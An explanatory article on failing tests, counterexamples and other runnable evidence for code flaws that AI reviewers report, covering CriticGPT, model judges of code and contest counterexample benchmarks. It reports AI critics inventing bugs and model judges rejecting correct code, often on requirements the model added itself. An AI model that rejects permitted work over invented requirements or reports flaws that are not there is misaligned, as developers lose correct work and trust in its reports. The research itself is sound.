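# Failing tests, counterexamples and other executable evidence for flaws that an AI reports

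## What a failing test proves and what it leaves to the judge

Executable evidence is material attached to a reported error that someone other than the reviewer can run or check by machine. The most common kind is a failing test. Other kinds are a counterexample, which is a concrete input for which the work gives a wrong result, and a proof of concept, which is a script or crafted input that triggers a bug in the real system. In mathematics, the equivalent is a proof step written in a formal language, which a program can verify. A written argument with none of these attached is a prose critique.

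The distinction matters more now that language models review code and proofs in bulk. Each error they report is a flaw claim, a statement that a piece of work contains a specific error, which may be true or false. The judge who decides whether to accept the claim may be a programmer, an open-source maintainer or another model, and usually has less time for each claim than a careful reading would take. A test that runs in a second seems to solve this problem.

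### One claim in three forms

Here is a small Python function:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose an AI reviewer claims that a function fails on an empty list. If the reviewer reports only "there is a bug in line 2", the judge knows where to look but not what to look for. If it explains that an empty list has length zero, so the function divides by zero, the judge has an argument to follow, and with one line of code, following it is no harder than running something. In a large codebase, the same sort of argument can depend on what six other files do, and a model can write it fluently even when it is wrong about those files.

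As a test, the claim looks like this:

```python
def test_average_of_empty_list():
    average([])
```

The run ends in a `ZeroDivisionError`. Nobody now needs to argue about whether the function crashes on an empty list. It does.

Whether the crash is a flaw depends on what the function is meant to do. If it is documented to return a number for every list, it is broken. If it is documented only for non-empty lists, the caller made the mistake, and the author may have intended the error. Python's own `statistics.mean`, for example, raises an error on empty data by design. *TOGA* (2021), a paper on generating tests with a neural network, describes a similar case in which a program calls `pop` to remove the top item from an empty stack. The call should raise an exception, so the correct test fails if no exception appears.

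### Four questions after the run

A judge who has seen a test fail still has to decide whether the test exercises the real code, whether its input is legitimate, whether its expected result is right, and whether the failure matters.

A test file for `average` could contain its own copy of the function, with the bug only in the copy. It could also fail because of a wrong import path, which has nothing to do with division. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, built a system that writes proofs of concept for AI-generated bug reports. When they checked artifacts by hand, they used rules to reject standalone programs that merely imitated the target software and runs that ended in an unrelated error. They also rejected artifacts that relied on invalid input or an unrealistic setup when the bug was reachable through normal use.

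Many reproducible failures turn out not to be bugs, because the input was not legitimate. `average(None)` crashes too, but few programmers would report it. In *Classification of Randomly Generated Test Cases*, Artho and Ma (2016) ran a random test generator on ten open-source Java libraries and collected 208 failing tests. They set aside more than half, mostly for using deprecated methods, internal packages or containers nested inside themselves, and merged variants among the rest, which left 56 distinct issues. Developers confirmed 23 of these, 27 were false, and six got no answer. In 22 of the 27 false cases, the documentation showed that the test had misused the library, for instance by passing a null value where this was forbidden or by using an object before initialising it.

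That generator was not a language model and could not read documentation, so an AI reviewer ought to do better. Goffi, Gorla and colleagues (2016) provide some evidence of how much reading helps in *Automatic generation of oracles for exceptional behaviors*. They used the comments in a method's source code to identify the exceptions it should raise, which cut the false positives of one test generator, EvoSuite, by 33%. Most of the false positives remained, and the technique can't help with a function like `average` above, which has no comments.

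Now suppose the reviewer writes a test that goes further and requires `average([])` to equal 0. This test also fails, but the 0 may be only the reviewer's assumption. A programmer could defend returning 0, returning a special "not a number" value, or raising an error with a clearer message. If the author meant the function to raise an error, the test is wrong and the code is right, but the test will still fail every time anyone runs it. Reproducing the failure therefore doesn't show whether the test or the code is wrong.

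A test failure can also be real but unimportant. Perhaps `average` should handle empty lists, but no part of the program ever produces one. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent that looks for bugs by writing tests of general properties, such as "sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once". The agent produced 984 bug reports across 100 Python packages. Based on manual review, an estimated 56% of the reports were valid (confidence interval 42% to 70%), and an estimated 32% were both valid and worth reporting. On these estimates, more than two in five of the valid bugs were not worth a developer's attention. The reviewers agreed only modestly in their first, independent verdicts, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and had to reach a consensus through discussion. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based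 Tests* (2026) ran the agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of 136 reports, not counting bugs that someone else had already reported, and some of the remaining reports were still waiting for a decision.

Developers sometimes settle the dispute by changing the documentation. Of the 23 issues that developers confirmed for Artho and Ma, eight led to a fix in the documentation and none in the code. Zhao and colleagues report two bugs that developers classified as intended behaviour but still addressed by revising the documentation. For `average`, developers could add a line stating that `xs` must not be empty. That would remove the flaw, even though the test would still crash the unchanged code.

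### The oracle problem

Software testers call whatever supplies the correct result the oracle. It may be a specification, a reference solution or a person who knows what the program is for. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys several decades of work on the difficulty of telling, for a given input, whether a program behaves as desired. Researchers had made great progress in generating inputs automatically, but much less in judging the outputs. The survey concludes that when no specification or other artifact will do, the last source of oracle information is a person who knows informally what the software should do.

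Crashes are the easiest failures to judge. Buffer overflows and segmentation faults, in which a program accesses memory it shouldn't, are errors under almost any specification, so a tool can flag them without knowing anything about the program. Barr and colleagues call this an implicit oracle. Wrong values are harder to judge. Suppose `average` used `//`, Python's integer division, in place of `/`. Then `average([1, 2])` would return 1, and the program would end normally without an error. To call the 1 wrong, the judge has to know from some source outside the run that the answer should be 1.5. The function's name may be enough here, but it would not be enough for a function that computes a tax rebate.

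*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test that fails from a test that should fail according to the true expected behaviour, which it describes as usually vague and sometimes unstated. *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser) similarly says that an oracle needs some form of human input to check anything beyond generic properties such as not crashing.

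Even a crash is not always a bug. Barr and colleagues note that a crash can be the desired outcome in a system whose purpose is to find crashes. A segmentation fault is nearly always a bug, but a `ZeroDivisionError` from a library function may be its ordinary way of reporting bad input. Of Artho and Ma's 56 Java issues, 40 were null-pointer exceptions, the kind most like the `average` case, and developers confirmed fewer than half of those. They confirmed most of the issues about equality. Java requires two equal objects to have the same hash code, a number used for fast lookup, and this rule applies to every class, whatever its author intended.

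An AI reviewer adds a complication, because the model that makes the claim often writes the expected result too. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model supplies or helps determine the oracle, and sorts them by what would support the verdict if someone challenged it. In 35 studies, the support was a written description of intended behaviour. In 17 it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 it was only the model's own knowledge. About half of the studies used no outside specification.

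A test that requires `average([])` to equal 0 may take that value from the documentation or from a guess by the model, and the result of the run is the same either way. Existing code is a poor source of expected values because an oracle that treats current behaviour as correct would record the `ZeroDivisionError` as the right answer and never flag it. Mughal and Bilal present their ordering of sources as a conceptual argument. They did not measure error rates, and a bad specification can be less reliable than a well-tested reference program.

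There may also be no single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that each system has one true oracle, on the grounds that software engineering is partly a social process and one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. It suggests letting the engineer who made a code change decide. That is sensible for `average`, since the engineer knows whether the plan included empty lists, but less suitable when the claim is that the plan itself was a mistake.

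### Finding a counterexample and failing to find one

`average` is correct only if it works on every list it has to accept, so one such list on which it fails is enough to refute the claim that it is correct. A counterexample that survives the four questions therefore establishes a flaw.

An unsuccessful search for a failing test does not prove that the reported flaw is absent. A reviewer could run the function on a million random non-empty lists without a failure and still not know whether it fails on the empty one. How much a failed search shows depends on what it covered. A function that takes a day of the week has seven possible inputs, so trying them all amounts to a proof. For a web browser or a compiler, the reviewer can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and may lack the hardware or build configuration that the bug needs. In their problem statement, Zhao and colleagues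 assume that a valid proof of concept implies a valid bug report, but not vice versa. Their system returns the same empty result whether the report is false or the system could not construct a demonstration.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports on patches that AI agents wrote to fix known issues in Python projects. A model wrote a test for each issue, and the researchers kept the test only if it failed on the code before the patch. They then ran it on the patched code. Rejecting the patch was right 82% of the time when the test still failed, but accepting it was right only 30% of the time when the test passed.

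Part of that gap comes from the sample. Of the 121 patches, 89 were defective, so a judge who rejected everything would have been right about 74% of the time, and one who accepted everything about 26%. The comparison is rough because earlier checks had dealt with some patches before the tests ran. Still, it makes the 82% less impressive and suggests that a single passing test gave the judge almost no information. The wrong rejections also occurred because some of the generated tests were too strict.

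The idea of relying on evidence from an untrusted source is older than AI review, and Guo and colleagues trace their approach to it. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that it obeys the host computer's safety rules. The host checks the proof with a small program of its own and need not trust the supplier. A certifying algorithm similarly supplies evidence with each answer. For example, an algorithm that tests whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match returns either such a colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of points, which makes one impossible. Either is easy to check, even if the algorithm that found it is long and full of bugs. These methods work because both sides have agreed in advance on what counts as correct. A proof that code obeys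 the safety rules doesn't help if the rules are wrong, and a proof checker can likewise accept a valid proof of a theorem that someone mistranslated into formal language.

### Measuring the judge

Two rates describe how well a judge handles claims about flaws. The confirmation rate is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that the judge accepts. Neither means much alone, since a judge who accepts every claim scores 100% on both. Evidence is useful to the extent that it raises the confirmation rate relative to the false acceptance rate.

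Many experiments instead measure whether the judge accepts or rejects the whole piece of work. Guo and colleagues define catch as the share of defective work that the judge rejects, and over-rejection as the share of acceptable work that the judge rejects. Catch equals the confirmation rate and over-rejection equals the false acceptance rate if the reviewer makes exactly one claim about each piece of work and names the real flaw whenever there is one, and if the judge rejects the work whenever it finds the claim convincing.

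In practice, catch and the confirmation rate don't always move together. A flaw that the reviewer never reports lowers catch but doesn't change the confirmation rate. A judge can also reject bad work for a bad reason. Suppose the reviewer falsely claims that `average([0])` crashes, and the judge believes it and rejects the function. If the function should have handled empty lists but doesn't, the rejection counts as a catch, even though the judge accepted a false claim.

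Over-rejection also rises with the number of false claims a reviewer makes. Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 5%, and a reviewer makes ten false claims about a correct program. If the judge's errors are independent and one accepted claim is enough for rejection, the program has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of getting through and about a 40% chance of being wrongly rejected.

### How far an artifact should move the judge

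Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of a reviewer's claims are true, and that the reviewer attaches a failing test to 70% of its true claims and 5% of its false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 140 of the 200 true ones and 40 of the 800 false ones come with a test. A judge who sees a claim with a test attached therefore has a 78% chance (140 out of 180) of looking at a true one.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse:

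odds after seeing the artifact = odds before × (share of true claims with an artifact ÷ share of false claims with an artifact)

The odds before are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The ratio in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 70 ÷ 5 = 14. Multiplying the two gives odds of 14 to 4, which is 78% again.

If the reviewer instead attaches a test to 95% of its claims, true and false alike, the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 4, so a claim with a test still has a 20% chance of being true. Even if every test runs and fails, the tests don't help the judge tell true claims from false ones, because both are equally likely to come with a test. This case is plausible, since the ordinary coding agents that Zhao and colleagues tested failed to reject 85% to 96% of the false bug reports they received.

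The same arithmetic applies to claims that come without a test. With the original figures, 60 of these are true and 760 are false, so such a claim is true about 7% of the time. That is lower than the 20% for all claims, but the drop depends on the reviewer being able to demonstrate most true flaws. If flaws are hard to demonstrate, so that tests appear for only 20% of true claims and 1% of false ones, a claim with a test is true 83% of the time and a claim without one is still true 17% of the time. In that case, a judge who rejected every claim without a test would lose four-fifths of the true ones.

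A judge can also improve the ratio by inspecting the artifacts. Suppose the judge applies the four questions to the tests from the reviewer who attaches them to 95% of claims, true or false alike, and passes 80% of the tests for true claims and 10% of those for false ones. The ratio rises from 1 to 8, and a claim whose test passes inspection is true 67% of the time. Passing only 10% of the tests for false claims is hard. The judge can easily reject a test that runs a private copy of the function, but it is harder to judge one that calls the real `average` on an empty list when nobody ever wrote down whether empty lists are allowed.

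## Written critiques of code without a test: OpenAI's CriticGPT

In June 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quoted lines of the program and commented on them. It did not run any code or supply tests, so its critiques are a useful baseline for measuring what a test adds.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the directory `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's full path started with the text `/safedir`. CriticGPT objected that a user could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. The objection was correct, because a path such as `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` would pass the check, but the judge had to think of that path. CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned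 writing to them.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the critic

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, so the training could reward code with bugs that the raters missed. CriticGPT was intended to help raters catch more of them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though it did not enforce this strictly. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

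The researchers used inserted bugs partly because they expected contractors to have trouble checking obscure claims about ordinary code. A contractor who has just inserted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

The evaluation used both inserted bugs and natural ones that an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were more realistic but easier for people to spot, since a person had already spotted them. Raters saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the known bug, whether it missed a severe problem, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem.

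The contractors who wrote the human critiques for comparison could run the code and consult manuals. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues do not mention whether the raters of the critiques could also run code, and describe no required procedure for checking a comment. The raters' main aid was the description of the known bug, which was little help in judging comments about anything else. Raters agreed with each other much more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it had invented a bug.

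### What the raters preferred

On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The 63% in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), refers to the comparison with ChatGPT. On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

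Both models also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that better human reviewers could surely outperform the models of the time.

None of these figures is a confirmation rate or a false acceptance rate. A rater could still prefer a critique that found a serious bug and invented another over one that found nothing, and probably should. But we can't tell from that preference whether the rater noticed that one of the bugs was invented.

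In a further experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably directed people to real errors, but the reviewers had no answer key, so some of the 24% may be false claims that they found convincing. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

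### More bugs found, more bugs invented

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each by its predicted human rating plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. The procedure chose the critique with the highest score, so a larger bonus produced longer critiques. The version they usually tested commented on four passages on average. They did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

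CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but more than the human reviewers. When contractors started from a CriticGPT draft, they often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own and were more complete than those of unaided contractors. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques in 60.4% of comparisons. OpenAI's announcement says people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time, but this figure also measures preference.

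A sample in the paper shows how hard it can be to decide which comments to delete. CriticGPT made two substantive comments on a short encryption program. One warned that the program imported its encryption library under the wrong name and risked a clash with an outdated library. The other warned that the program threw away a tag needed to check that nobody had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but do not say which. A judge can see from the code that it throws the tag away, but has to know how the library's developers package it to assess the warning about the name.

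### Two contest programs and no way to run them

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report an experiment in which each question had a definite right answer. They took difficult programming contest problems and sampled many ChatGPT solutions until they had pairs in which one program passed the problem's test suite and the other failed. Contractors saw both programs with one CriticGPT-style critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed without being able to run code.

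Accuracy was slightly higher with the critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contractors did worse as the problems got harder. The critic was an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and ran without the search procedure.

This is weaker evidence against written critiques than it may appear. The researchers used a great deal of computing power to find wrong solutions that looked right, and very little on each critique. They report that the critics could not spot the resulting bugs, so the contractors seldom had a correct explanation to accept or reject. Critics would also have to find a bug before they could write a test for it. The researchers did not run a version in which contractors could execute the programs, so the experiment does not measure how much execution would have helped. With a counterexample input, the usual evidence against a contest program,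 the contractors would at least not have had to choose between two plausible arguments.

### What OpenAI built afterwards

CriticGPT reviewed short answers and had no access to other files. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI's earlier research, including CriticGPT, "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They describe its successor, a reviewer based on the GPT-5 series that can search the whole codebase and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, but the comparison does not separate the effect of running code from that of seeing more files.

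OpenAI also changed its goal, accepting that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate measures how useful the comments are in daily work, but it is only a rough guide to whether they are correct, since a developer may make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment or postpone fixing a real bug.

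### When the judge is also a model

People judged CriticGPT's output, but many systems now use a model to decide whether code is acceptable. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on about 2,700 Java and Python functions and found that even the best one often misjudged whether the code was correct.

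Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied which way such judges err. They took more than 700 small Python tasks from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each. Five models read the written requirement and one of the programs, then judged whether the code met the requirement, without running it. Of the three prompts used, the first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no.

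With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs and 35.9% of the correct MBPP programs. When it had to explain and fix, these rates rose to 73.2% and 87.9%. It also caught more bugs, but it had little room to improve. On HumanEval, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

GPT-4o was an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.5's over-rejection on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 25.6% to 34.1%. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised over-rejection for all five models on every benchmark.

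The exact rates vary with the experimental setup. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), the same two researchers had found that GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs with a yes-or-no prompt, nearly twice the later figure. A prompt that made it describe the required behaviour and the code's actual behaviour, then compare them, cut this to 14.6%. But that experiment measured only correct programs, so the prompt may also have made GPT-4o accept more buggy ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of model judges in software engineering, likewise describes their decisions as sensitive to the model, the task format and the prompt's wording. None of the five models in the 2026 study is now among the strongest.

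Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the model had added, 13.2% on a supposed mistake in handling a boundary case, and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement.

When models correctly rejected buggy code, they often explained the cause incorrectly, but the rejection still counts as a catch. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's explanations matched the type of bug in 59.1% of its correct rejections, with GPT-4o itself as the grader.

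### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen then built a filter that tests a model's rejection by running code. It applies only when the model has rejected a program and supplied a corrected version. GPT-4o first writes extra tests based on the requirement. The filter then runs both the original program and the proposed fix on these tests and on the benchmark's own, and decides as follows:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Decision |
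|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests alone and ask the model again, up to twice; keep the rejection if this settles nothing |

The proposed fix can therefore be evidence for or against the claimed flaw. If it passes where the original fails, this suggests that the flaw is real and that the tests can be satisfied. If it behaves exactly like the original, the model has tried to fix something that was not broken. But the fix matters less than the tests, because in the first two rows the filter accepts the original program regardless of how the fix performs.

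Averaged over the five models, over-rejection fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The models accepted slightly more buggy code. On QuixBugs, which often has shallow tests, the average share of buggy code they accepted rose from 14.5% to 16.5%.

These are large improvements, but the filter had an unusual advantage. The correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, and the filter could run the benchmarks' own tests. A judge with a good test suite can reject many false claims without asking for a fix. More often in code review, no existing test covers the disputed behaviour, so the filter has to rely on GPT-4o's tests, whose expected results may be wrong.

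### The cost of rejecting a false comment

Suppose a reviewer writes that a program's logic is missing a step. To reject the claim, the judge has to work out which step the reviewer might mean, what the program is required to do, and whether any permitted input could expose the problem. If the reviewer instead supplies a test and it passes, the judge can discard that evidence without reconstructing the reviewer's argument, though the program may still have the flaw.

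Even experts can find it hard to check a written critique of code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as OpenAI's post, Trębacz (2025) discussed the company's experience of deploying its reviewer. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI had hired to evaluate comments found it very hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. Trębacz herself sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out that it was right only after investigating for an hour.

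Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth a developer's attention:

value = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a comment has a 20% chance of being right, would save 120 minutes if it is right, and would cause 10 minutes of further disruption if it is wrong. If checking it takes 50 minutes, the expected loss is 34 minutes (24 − 50 − 8 = −34). If a test reduces the average check to 10 minutes, the same comment has an expected gain of 6 minutes.

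That saving depends on false claims producing tests that pass. If the model had to name an input and take the expected result from the requirement, it probably could not support many of the vague complaints about logic in Jin and Chen's study. But about a quarter of the wrongful rejections were based on a requirement that the model had invented or misread, and a test based on the same mistake would still fail on correct code.

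## Counterexample inputs for wrong contest programs

A common programming exercise asks for the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount. This program takes as many of the largest coin as it can, then moves on to the next largest:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    used = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        used += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
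    return used
```

Suppose a program has to find the fewest coins that make a given amount, and the problem allows any set of coins that includes a 1. The program always takes the largest coin that fits, which programmers call a greedy strategy. Given coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, it takes a 4 and two 1s and returns 3. Two 3s also make 6, so the answer should be 2.

To check this counterexample, a judge runs the program once and adds 3 and 3. A prose critique might instead say that taking the largest coin first can leave a remainder that needs extra coins, so the program does not always use the fewest. That is true here, but the judge has to work out whether it ever happens with the permitted coins. The same critique would be false for a problem that allows only coins of 1, 5 and 10, because each coin divides the next and the greedy program always uses the fewest coins. It would sound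 just as convincing there, but the critic could not support it with a failing input.

### How contest sites check a counterexample

On some contest sites, users can "hack" each other's programs by submitting an input that breaks them. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a site popular in China. A small program called a validator first checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The site then runs a reference solution and the targeted program on the input and compares their outputs. If a problem has several right answers, a checker program tests whether the targeted program's output meets the requirements. After a successful hack, UOJ adds the input to its tests and rejudges every program that had full marks.

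This procedure removes most of the questions a judge would normally have to settle about a failing test. The site runs the real program, the validator rejects invalid inputs, the reference solution supplies the correct result, and every failure counts under contest rules. The validator, the reference solution or the checker could still contain a mistake, and whether a slow program exceeds its time limit can depend on the hardware. Xu and colleagues left out some old hacks because the programs no longer failed on UOJ's current machines.

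### The REFUTE benchmark

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check to test whether language models could find inputs that make wrong programs fail. Their benchmark, REFUTE, draws on contests held on the site Codeforces between January 2024 and January 2025. They started with 647 problems and removed 152 that needed more than a simple comparison of outputs, then another 92 that were too easy. For each of the remaining 403, they picked one program that had given a wrong answer. They preferred programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before someone "hacked" them by finding an input that made them fail, then programs that had passed many tests before failing. They also gave a small bonus to programs by expert authors.

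Sinha and colleagues also removed 58 programs that were too easy to break. A model that saw only the problem statement wrote a generator of random inputs, and each of these programs failed on one of those inputs within a minute. They removed another 21 programs that contained deliberate traps, code that gave a wrong output only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. They suggest that the programmers may have planted these traps to bait hackers. That left 324 programs.

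The model under test receives the problem statement and the wrong program, and has to write a script that prints one input. The script lets the model produce an input with thousands of numbers without writing out each one. The input counts as a counterexample if it passes the validator and the wrong program's output differs from the reference solution's.

The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs when given only instructions, and 8.9% when also shown three worked examples. Letting it run code before answering did not help. Sinha and colleagues estimated that the same model could solve 48.7% of the problems from scratch, and concluded that finding a flaw in a solution can sometimes be harder for a model than solving the problem.

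The study's design partly explains the gap. The researchers estimated the 48.7% from the model's contest rating instead of having it solve the problems. They also selected wrong programs that were hard to break, but did not similarly select problems that were hard to solve. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) sampled wrong Codeforces programs across three levels of difficulty, and the best of its 19 models broke 43.8%. Two experienced human competitors broke 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems, so models were well behind people on this less selective set too.

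### Results from newer models

These scores are out of date. Xu and colleagues built a larger benchmark from UOJ, with 479 programs that failed the standard tests and 1,046 that passed them but later failed on an input submitted by a user. In a single attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found a failing input for 61.4% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. It solved only 38.8% of the benchmark's problems. All eight models found failing inputs for a larger share of programs, even in the harder second group, than the share of problems they solved, which is the opposite of the pattern in REFUTE. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the problems to solve included extra ones from UOJ's own contests, which are known for their difficulty.

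Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the UOJ programs in *Beyond the Verdict*. GPT-5.5 found counterexamples for 77.0% of the harder group and Claude Opus 4.8 for 67.1%, each in one attempt and without running any code. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 20% in both studies, so the higher figures probably come from better models rather than an easier procedure.

Repeated attempts also help. With them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found counterexamples for 93 of 100 programs sampled from the harder group. Many failed attempts are acceptable when each one is checked automatically, but the critic's computing costs add up. Xu and colleagues estimate that using language models to check all of UOJ's submissions, with many attempts each, would cost about $100,000 a year, compared with less than $500 for conventional judging.

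Some of the new counterexamples expose gaps in the official tests. Xu and colleagues sampled 5,060 programs with full marks, mostly from problems where users had found many hacks, and GPT-OSS-120B produced counterexamples for more than 10% of them. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent that targets programs on which a benchmark's own tests and the official tests disagree.

Deng and colleagues give an example from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The problem asks for a list of numbers that satisfies certain limits, or −1 if there is none. One program with full marks used 0 internally to mean "no lower limit given", although 0 was also a permitted limit. An AI critic noticed this and wrote an input asking for a one-number list with a minimum of 0. The program printed −1, even though the list containing just 0 works. Like the coin example, this takes seconds to confirm, and the judge doesn't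 need the reference solution.

### Finding the input and knowing the answer

A critic of a contest program only has to find an input on which the program fails, because the reference solution supplies the correct output. Ordinary code review usually has no reference solution, so a critic who writes a test also has to state the correct result.

Suppose a critic tests the greedy program with coins 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 10. The program returns 4 (4+4+1+1), but three coins are enough (4+3+3). This input can expose the bug, but if the critic miscalculates the correct answer as 2, its test will fail on the greedy program and on every correct program. If the critic makes the same mistake as the program and requires 4, the test will pass and miss the bug.

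In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) evaluated generated tests on short Python functions, which are much simpler than contest problems. Their hardest set had 170 faulty functions written by models, each of which passed between 50% and 95% of the tests. For every generated test, they recorded separately whether the input made the faulty function give a wrong result, whether the stated output was correct, and whether both were true.

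They compared three methods. In the first, the model wrote any valid test from the task description, without seeing the faulty code. In the second, it saw the code and had to write a test that would fail. The third used a model they had trained for this task with a method called UTGen. To make the training data, they had a model put bugs into correct programs and looked for inputs on which the two versions differed. The correct program then supplied the expected output, and a model wrote an explanation of why that output was right.

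| Model | Method | Input exposes the bug | Stated output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked for a failing test | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained with UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked for a failing test | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
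| Qwen2.5 32B | Trained with UTGen | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | Any valid test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | Asked for a failing test | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% |

Asking the 7B model for a failing test raised the share of inputs that exposed the bug by 13.5 percentage points but lowered the share of correct outputs by 16.5 points, so the number of useful tests hardly rose. Prasad and colleagues' explanation is that inputs that break a nearly correct function tend to be unusual cases, for which the right answer is harder to work out.

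The trade-off between finding bug-exposing inputs and stating correct outputs is less general than suggested. When asked for a failing test, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o found about twice as many bug-exposing inputs, and their stated outputs became slightly more accurate. Even so, when GPT-4o found an input that exposed the bug, it gave the correct output only 61% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained 7B model. All of these models are old now, and the newer benchmarks don't measure whether a model can state the correct output, because the reference solution supplies it.

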